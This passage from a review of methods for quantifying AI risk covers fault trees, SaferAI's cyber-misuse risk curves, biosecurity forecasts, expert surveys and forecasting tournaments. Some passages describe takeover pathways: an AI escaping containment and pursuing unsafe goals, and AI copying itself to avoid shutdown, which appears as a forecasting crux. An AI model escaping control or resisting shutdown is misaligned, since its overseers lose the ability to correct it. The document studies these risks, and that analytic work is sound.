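Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* (2025), suggests combining the two approaches. A list of survival routes may be incomplete, so its total is an upper bound on the probability of doom. It might omit, for instance, the possibility that many misaligned superhuman systems hold one another in check, in which case people could survive without aligning or overseeing them. A list of premises leading to doom leaves out other paths to disaster, so its total is a lower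 bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong. Dung sees little use in adding a catch-all category for missed routes, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of.

Cappelen and colleagues accepted the point in principle and were willing to add the standoff between AI systems as a fifth route. They doubted that their method overstates the risk by much. They compared the method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. A host who has considered illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons the friend might stay away.

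Dung's bounds hold only if the probabilities in each list are right. In the example with two worlds, a forecaster who multiplied the averages would report an upper bound of 6.25 percent when the risk is 32.8 percent.

### Trees with "and" and "or" branches

Engineers have long used fault trees to study accidents at nuclear power plants. A fault tree puts the accident at the top and its possible causes on branches below. At an "and" gate, every cause below has to occur, so the analyst multiplies their conditional probabilities, and adding a cause can only lower the total. At an "or" gate, any one cause is enough, so adding a cause can only raise the total. If two independent projects each have a 30 percent chance of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent.

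Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built such a tree for an AI that repeatedly improves its own hardware or software until it can dominate the world. Near the top is an "and" gate with six conditions:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds the AI that starts the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
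- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The tree allows for alternatives lower down, such as different ways a project might build the first system. But a forecaster who gave each of the six conditions a 50 percent probability would still get 1.6 percent, as with any other six-step chain.

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in the 2016 model. They considered many of the quantities highly uncertain and thought rigorous estimates would require much more research. They used the tree to show where interventions would act. For instance, review boards could steer researchers away from risky projects, and one AI could stop another from gaining a decisive advantage.

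The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to map the main disagreements about AI risk and how they depend on one another, as groundwork for a quantitative model. When Alex Bates wrote *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, MTAIR had not supplied definitive probabilities, so he collected his own as a stopgap. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive model that uses probabilities, but the model is based on Carlsmith's argument.

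*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* uses a partly disjunctive model, meaning one with some "or" branches. The model has separate estimates for several categories of catastrophe and for the chance of recovering from them. The resulting probability of an existential catastrophe is about as high if people keep control of AI as if they lose it. If that is right, a chain of premises that covers only loss of control could miss much of the danger.

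### One simulation and three averages

Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, wrote his essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy. The fund estimated a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if artificial general intelligence arrives, and gave 3 percent as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans.

Bates surveyed 42 people who follow AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. He asked them for the probability of each step in a chain modeled on Carlsmith's, but he assumed that AGI would arrive and left out disasters that people cause on purpose. He ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer for every step and multiplied the answers.

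| Way of summarizing the 5,000 results | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |
| Median | just under 3% |
| Ordinary mean | about 9.7% |

The results vary widely because the answers are multiplied, so one very low answer keeps the product low even if the others are high. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and a sixth answer of 100 percent doesn't raise that. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3 percent, but about 5 percent gave a risk of 50 percent or more. Bates concluded that the world is probably low-risk, with a small chance that the danger is far greater than most people think.

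Bates also asked the survey's respondents for the overall probability, which allows a rough test of Soares's complaint. Their pooled direct answer was 23.2 percent, while their pooled answers to the separate steps multiplied to 18.7 percent. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. Splitting the question therefore lowered the total by a fifth to a quarter. The gap was much larger for the superforecasters who studied Carlsmith's premises. Their overall estimate was five times the product of their medians for the separate premises.

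Part of each gap may come from pooling the answers before multiplying them, which hides any tendency for the same people to give high answers throughout. Bates's simulation has this problem too. Suppose half of the respondents answer 90 percent to three premises and the other half answer 10 percent. The average of their individual totals is 36.5 percent. If each run takes its three answers from randomly chosen people, the average falls to 12.5 percent and half of the runs come out below 1 percent. The simulation treats the premises as unrelated, and more runs can't correct a mistake in the structure, as Pindyck argued about climate models.

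Readers of the essay mostly argued about which average to use. Bates took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity sees no sign of aliens. If there is a 50 percent chance of 10 billion alien civilizations and a 50 percent chance of none, the average is 5 billion, yet nobody should be surprised to find none. That average is misleading because the question is whether any civilizations exist. But in Bates's simulation each result is already a probability, so the ordinary mean of the results is the overall chance of catastrophe.

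Suppose half the boats in a harbor have a hidden flaw. A flawed boat has a 50 percent chance of sinking this year, and a sound one has a 1 percent chance. A company that insures all of them should expect 25.5 percent to sink. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9 percent, and an insurer that based its prices on that figure would charge too little to cover its claims. Bates's results show the same problem. The 5 percent of runs with a risk of at least 50 percent add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is more than his headline figure of 1.6 percent.

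The geometric mean of the odds is easier to justify for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, and some forecasters recommend it for this. Bates's runs are harder to classify because they mix different people's answers and then treat each mixture as a possible world. He acknowledged that people could dispute whether 1.6 percent represents fair betting odds, and he cared more about the spread of results than about any single summary.

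The spread does matter for some decisions. A boat owner deciding whether to pay for an inspection needs to know that the risk is either 1 or 50 percent, because the inspection would show which. Bates similarly urged funders to spend more on finding out whether the world is low-risk or high-risk. He thought the most informative question was whether people could contain a misbehaving system before it disempowered humanity. But the respondents' answers may differ because their hunches differ, and research can tell these worlds apart only if the disagreement reflects a fact that can be discovered, like the flaw in the boat.

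## Risk curves that tie a measured capability to harm

A damage function for AI would depend on a measured capability, but none of the estimates built from premises does. Since 2025, several groups have asked experts the narrower question of how much harm society should expect each year if an AI system can pass a particular test. Most of this work concerns people using AI as a tool for crime and terrorism. These harms are smaller than an AI takeover, but some happen often enough to be counted.

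### From an attack to a yearly loss

The most detailed curves come from SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

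The team estimates the probability of success by breaking an attack into steps, using a public catalog of what attackers do. Every step has to succeed, so the team multiplies the conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith does in his argument. The team starts with a world where attackers get no useful help from AI, then asks how AI would change each number.

In one scenario, gangs of about ten people attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware. They copy a company's data, lock its files and demand payment.

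| Quantity | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $102 million |

The steps behind the 6.4 percent differ widely in difficulty. A gang that has gained high-level access has an estimated 85 percent chance of mapping the company's network and a 65 percent chance of spreading through it. The estimates are 90 percent for collecting data, 90 percent for keeping contact with the gang's own servers and 80 percent for locking the files. These five probabilities multiply to 36 percent, so those of the remaining steps, including getting in, must multiply to about 18 percent.

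Murray and colleagues took most of the evidence from security companies, surveys and government agencies. For the damage figure, for example, they added $650,000 for recovery to $165,000 for ransom. They calculated the ransom amount by assuming that 30 percent of victims pay an average of $550,000.

They could also compare the result with actual ransom payments. If every member of a ransomware gang earned as much as the people in this scenario, gangs worldwide would collect about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The comparison covers only ransom, which is a fifth of the damage in the scenario, and it relies on a rough guess about how many people work in ransomware gangs. But nobody can make even this kind of check on a forecast of AI takeover.

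### Adding AI to the estimate

The team measured AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An expert considers an AI that can solve puzzles up to a certain difficulty and estimates, for instance, how likely a gang using it would be to break into a company's network. The expert then repeats the estimate for harder puzzles, which gives several points on a curve.

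An earlier SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), drew a single curve of this kind, for the chance that a criminal group succeeds in developing and deploying malware. It estimated that the AI models of the time might raise that chance by 5 to 10 percent.

The full study required far more judgments because the ransomware scenario has ten quantities, each with five levels of difficulty. Every expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They answered alone, discussed their differences in an online workshop and answered again. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the figure for attackers without it. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

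The team then combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which others and attaches probabilities to the links. A simulation draws values from the network many times, using one expert's answers throughout each run, so an expert who is pessimistic about every step stays pessimistic. Bates's simulation of takeover risk lost this pattern by mixing answers from different people.

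Only the small-business scenario uses estimates from human experts. For the other eight, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary specialists, and one human expert reviewed the results for implausible values. When the team tried both methods on the small-business scenario, the simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total losses, in places more than ten times the simulated figure.

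The table gives the simulated specialists' results for the small-business scenario. The first number in each cell is the most likely value, and the range covers the middle 90 percent of the simulation.

| Quantity | With AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang each year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Probability of success | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
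| Yearly loss | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The lower probabilities of success here can't be compared with the earlier 6.4 percent for attackers without AI. That figure comes from multiplying best guesses, while these are the most likely values in a skewed distribution whose average is much higher.

Moving from the AI of late 2025 to the stronger one roughly doubles the most likely loss. At either level, the top of the range is about 100 to 200 times the bottom. For a regulator using this curve to set a maximum test score, the choice of estimate within the range would matter far more than the score.

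In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. In espionage and in ransomware against large companies, it lowered it. The language model reasoned that an unreliable tool might slow down skilled attackers, but arithmetic also contributed. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method calculates an average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

Suppose the estimate without AI has a most likely value of 10, a range of 2 to 90 and an average of 22. If the simulated specialist raises the most likely value to 12 to account for AI but narrows the range to 6 to 20, the average falls to about 12. AI then appears to make attackers weaker, only because the new range leaves out the uncertainty in the original estimate. Murray and colleagues identify this problem and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

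### Where a test score misleads

This kind of curve needs a single scale of difficulty, and real systems don't follow one. The strongest agent in the BountyBench results solved five tasks, which SaferAI had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting with the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that. The run is 14 tasks long, because 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 and a 15th task would bring the total to 120. The model therefore treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it failed 12 of them and solved three much harder ones.

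Some of the steps also have little to do with either benchmark. The AI of late 2025 increased losses most in the amateur fraud scenario, mainly because it writes convincing personal emails, yet neither benchmark tests persuasion. The team even linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang could lock files.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed such methods. They concluded that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and provide little evidence of how likely people are to use it or how much damage would follow. They also warn that most current models treat their inputs as independent without good reason. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be correlated.

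Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues adapted SaferAI's method in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to compare different AI companies' safety limits. They rejected Cybench because the best models already solved about 93 percent of it, so the score could hardly rise further however dangerous later models became.

They used a simulated company network instead, in which an attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps. But GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so the average number of steps did not reflect a large difference in how often the attack succeeded, which is what matters to a victim. Ten runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely, since two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to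 56 percent.

The harm estimates on the vertical axis are no more reliable. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure includes spending on defense but excludes stolen intellectual property. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If AI increased cybercrime by 10 percent, the extra harm would be $1.7 billion a year using the FBI's figure and $50 billion using the global estimate. Yearly losses need no discount rate, so the value judgments that dominate climate models matter less here, but modelers still have to decide which harms to count.

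Under their central assumptions, Anterola and colleagues calculate that keeping the extra harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require limiting attackers to 1.5 percent of the access a public release would give them. This implies that a public release would cause roughly $67 billion in extra harm a year. They chose the inputs as illustrations and do not base their proposed safety limit on the result. They would tighten safeguards as soon as a model can reliably finish the simulated attack at least some of the time, whatever the dollar estimate.

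SaferAI's curves also hold defenses fixed. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can get around a model's safeguards, and they leave out companies' use of AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. Climate modelers face a similar problem with adaptation, but cyber defenders can respond within days. A standard Bayesian network can't easily represent attackers and defenders responding to each other, because its arrows can't form a loop.

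### Epidemics and a condition already met

Researchers have almost no record of attacks with biological weapons from which to estimate a baseline risk. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or deliberate release, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The resulting paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent a year.

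The institute then asked how the answer would change if AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting. The median rose to 1.5 percent. Several other hypothetical capabilities led to similar increases.

The extra 1.2 percentage points would mean at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, since each such epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people. The true expected toll could be far larger, because the question sets a minimum number of deaths but no maximum. An epidemic that kills 200,000 people counts the same as one that kills 200 million.

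Most participants did not expect AI to surpass people on the virology test until after 2030, but it had already done so when the study appeared. Taken at face value, the experts' answers therefore implied a yearly risk of 1.5 percent, five times their baseline estimate.

Their mistake also makes the 1.5 percent harder to interpret. Someone who expects AI to pass the test in the 2030s would take a pass by 2028 as a sign that AI had advanced surprisingly fast, probably in many other ways too. Part of the fivefold increase may reflect those other abilities rather than the ones the test measures. An expert who learned that AI had passed early, with no epidemic so far, might reasonably decide that the test is a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

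The participants also considered safeguards, and the study identified ways to reduce the risk, so the risk depends on more than a model's score on the virology test.

Events will do little to show whether the experts were right. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 percent if the yearly risk is 0.3 percent, and 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent. After ten years without one, a forecaster who initially considered the two estimates equally likely would still give the higher one a 47 percent chance.

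*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts test results into expected annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six specialists and five superforecasters supplied estimates to compare with the author's own. The report presents the result as a demonstration of a method and calls for better evidence. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical safety limit for biology and concluded that there was too little evidence to support one.

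### Losses outside the record

The expected yearly loss from ordinary ransomware is a poor guide to rare disasters. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, and that people asked for an average are bad at allowing for extreme cases. They suggest modeling the tail separately.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* links AI capability to harm for one kind of disaster, a self-spreading program that destroys data. Its pilot survey asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite hacking tools. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The assumption is more closely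 tied to harm than a puzzle score is, because it describes what attackers can do in practice, but no benchmark can establish that it is true.

Experts asked about worms can draw on the damage worms have caused before. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses harms that nobody has yet thought of. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible AI disasters and that a separate group of insurance specialists estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Insurers in the United States already do something similar for terrorism. A government program gives them the time, place and weather of an imaginary attack, and they estimate what they would have to pay.

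Carpenter and colleagues build on the compound Poisson model, which insurers use for losses that arrive at random times and in random sizes:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss by time t, N(t) is the number of disasters by then, and each Z is the cost of one disaster. Suppose disasters arrive at an average rate of 0.2 a year and cost $50 billion on average. The expected loss is 0.2 × $50 billion, or $10 billion a year. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. The same calculation turns a cumulative hazard into a probability.

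The average loss is a poor guide to the worst cases. In the simplest version of the model, losses follow an exponential distribution, in which large losses quickly become very rare. About one disaster in 22,000 would then cost at least ten times the average, or $500 billion in this example. With a fat-tailed distribution that has the same average (a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5), one in 164 would. A few small incidents would not be enough to tell which distribution is right, so this model has the same problem that Weitzman identified in climate economics.

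The paper sorts disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on the historical record assigns zero probability to the last two groups. Each new story moves a disaster from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where an insurer can price it.

Adding stories can only raise the total, as adding a cause does at an "or" gate in a fault tree. Writers could therefore make AI look more dangerous just by producing more stories, especially if several describe the same disaster in different words. This is one reason Carpenter and colleagues want the insurers to work independently of the writers. They argue that a detailed story can also reduce fear by showing everything that would have to go wrong. When insurers price terrorism, they know something about what explosions do to buildings, but they have no such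 knowledge of how an AI system might seize control of a government.

Without using numbers, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six kinds of catastrophe step by step, including a sudden and a gradual loss of control. Each map runs from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For a biological weapon, these are a model with dangerous knowledge, the release of a pathogen, and mass injury and death. The maps help people see where they could intervene. They also show how much a curve from test score to deaths leaves out, because a safeguard at any step in between would change the curve.

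### The attacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks offer the best chance to check a risk curve against events. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to stronger models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

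Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

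Only the Japanese figures are counts. The regulator received 830 reports in 16 days, or about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7 a day in spring. At the spring rate, it would have expected at most about 107 reports in 16 days, so chance can't explain the roughly eightfold increase.

SaferAI's simulated specialists expected a much smaller increase than the human experts did. Their most likely values for the small-business scenario imply about 2.2 times as many ransomware attempts with the stronger AI as with no AI. The Japanese figures therefore seem to support the human experts. But the regulator counts many kinds of breaches, and people suspect AI played a part in many of them but don't know how many. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI was involved, and that sources disagree widely about damage. A single flaw in widely used software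 could also produce hundreds of reports at once.

Murray and colleagues found that the number of attempts per attacker was not the main reason for higher losses in any scenario. The simulated specialists had reasoned that attackers who tried more often would run short of equipment and risk arrest. But the British agency described attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, though no more sophisticated, which suggests that AI did raise the number of attempts. This is evidence against the specialists' reasoning, but the agency gave no figures for attempts per attacker.

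The timing is the biggest problem for a curve based on Cybench. The best models could solve nearly all of the benchmark by July, so their scores could barely have risen by October, when the reports in Japan surged. Something else changed, such as the abilities of cheap open models, the trade in stolen access or the number of criminals who had learned to use the tools.

For a fair test, researchers would need to publish a prediction beforehand. They could give a range for a count, such as monthly breach reports in Japan, at each level of ability that open models might reach. Comparison with a world without AI is also becoming harder. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks without AI to become so rare, or so hard to identify, that researchers will have to run controlled experiments in which some participants work without it.

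Passing such a test would validate a curve only for common attacks. The number of breaches in October can help correct an estimate of how often gangs succeed against small companies, but it provides almost no information about the chance of a worm that causes $10 billion in damage. It provides even less about the chance of an AI system acting against everyone's wishes, including those of the criminals who use it.

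## What surveys, forecasting tournaments and interest rates say

Most estimates of the probability of an AI takeover come from asking people. In 2015, Robert Pindyck proposed doing the same for climate change. He argued that the damage function already reflects the modeler's opinion, so economists should openly ask many experts how likely a very large loss is and base policy on the answers.

### Pindyck's survey of climate experts

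Pindyck surveyed climate researchers in 2016, and *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018) reports the results. He took the most-cited tenth of recent climate publications in five fields and emailed 6,833 of their authors. About 1,000 responded, and 534 sets of answers remained after he dropped the unusable and most extreme ones.

He asked how likely it was that, without new climate policy, warming would reduce world output in 2066 by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. He also asked how much emissions growth would have to fall to prevent a loss of 20 percent or more. None of the questions mentioned temperature, because a 20 percent loss matters equally whether it comes from extreme warming or from an economy that copes badly with mild warming.

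The social cost of carbon is then the value of the avoided losses divided by the emissions cut. In one of Pindyck's examples, avoiding the worst outcomes is worth $89 trillion and requires a cut of 1.1 trillion tons, which gives $81 a ton. The discount rate matters less here than in DICE because a higher rate shrinks both the value of the avoided losses and the emissions cut. Raising it from 2.5 to 6 percent lowers the result only from $121 to $65.

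The experts disagreed widely. The losses they thought most likely for 2066 ranged from 2 to 30 percent of output, and curves fitted to all their answers put the chance of a loss of 20 percent or more at about 26 percent. Pindyck calculated a cost of carbon for each expert, using the same 3 percent discount rate, and the average was $291 a ton. About a third of the figures were below $100 and a few were above $1,000. The average was $316 for climate scientists and $174 for economists.

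Pooling the answers gave $209 to $295, depending on the shape of the fitted curve. Keeping only people who were fairly confident in their probabilities and removing more of the extreme answers cut the range to about a third of that, $67 to $86.

In 2015 Pindyck expected experts to agree more easily on the chance of disaster than on the details of a model. After the survey, he declined to offer a single figure. He worried that people with strong views were more likely to respond, and that some might have exaggerated to influence policy. But even the lowest estimates were well above the roughly $40 the US government was using.

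Howard and Sylvan (2016) suggested using expert surveys to calibrate the climate models rather than to replace them. SaferAI uses expert judgment this way in its cyberattack curves. For AI takeover, survey researchers usually ask respondents directly for the final probability.

### What AI researchers answer, and how the wording matters

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey in the fall of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals. The survey gave random subsets of respondents differently worded questions about disaster.

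| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first event, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

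The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, and the samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

Headlines reported the median answer, a 5 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey behind them. A planner who weighted every answer to the first question equally would instead use the mean, which is more than three times the median.

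Questions about dates were even more sensitive to wording. The implied wait until machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task was 17 years when respondents named the year, and 34 years when they gave probabilities for fixed years. The combined forecast was 2047. When AI Impacts asked a similar-sounding question, about automating every occupation, the forecast was 2116.

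Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Showing them example odds of other rare events lowered their estimates nearly a millionfold. The effect might be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers.

The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from the first one in the table. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60 percent band. They had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and their question included an extra phrase about AI developing "unimpeded", so any difference from the result in the table could have several causes.

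AI Impacts' survey had a 15 percent response rate, which its *FAQ* defends as better than the 4 percent of a larger survey of AI researchers. A low rate doesn't prove bias, but worried researchers may have been either more or less willing to answer than others.

Differences in how much experts know about AI safety could also explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew the least about these ideas were the least worried. Studying the arguments about AI risk might persuade people, or people who already find the arguments convincing might be more likely to study them.

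Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the first question in the table. Their answers show how developers have trained them to discuss the subject but add little independent evidence about the risk, because models learn from human writing, including these same surveys.

The word "catastrophic" causes further confusion. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, explains that a catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale intangible harm. By one estimate, cybercrime already costs several times $100 billion a year, so the panel's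 result has little bearing on the chance of extinction.

### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as forecasts. The table gives the median answers to its two main questions about AI by 2100.

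| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the human population below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists' estimates were about six times as high for the first event and eight times as high for the second. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates. Superforecasters who studied Carlsmith's premises the following year also gave low overall probabilities.

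In April and May 2023 the institute paired 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 specialists who were worried about AI, to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarize the other's case well. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

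The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a growing economy would not qualify. The institute also asked about an event that kills more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The skeptics' median was 1 percent, about eight times their answer under the stricter definition, and the other group's was 32 percent.

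The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Skeptics would become more worried if the answer were yes, and the other side would become less worried if it were no. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

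Resolving a single crux does so little to change a person's estimate of the risk because the current estimate must equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of a reassuring discovery that would lower the estimate to 6.2 percent. If the discovery doesn't happen, the estimate must rise to 29.7 percent. A discovery can change the estimate dramatically only if the person considers it unlikely.

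The worried group and the skeptics both thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics expected this by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction or a halving of the population, at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore disagreement about when the harm would happen.

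The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* disagreed about whether this was wise. One thought that predictions of unprecedented events have to rely on theory, since past events will always support the skeptic. Another agreed that this probably explained the difference, but replied that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is closer to the evidence the skeptics wanted than anything they had seen in 2023.

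### The expert panel

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

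The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, is the most relevant to a damage function. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, depending on how far AI progresses by 2030.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
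| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The table therefore gives two points on a curve relating AI capability to risk, with capability described in words instead of test scores. The rapid column implies a hazard rate of roughly 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and 0.1 percent afterward.

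The difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of a slowdown. The slow scenario doesn't specify progress after 2030, so its AI may be just as capable by 2100. An expert might also associate rapid progress with other dangers, such as a race between companies.

Estimates were much higher for less extreme harms. The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The superforecasters' low estimates in 2022 concerned only the most extreme harms, and their higher estimate here shows that they are not complacent about AI in general.

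An early result from the panel shows how easily survey answers can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critical post about the panel's report, pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would later choose "rapid" as the best description. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording.

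### How good were the forecasts?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the AI progress that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
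| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
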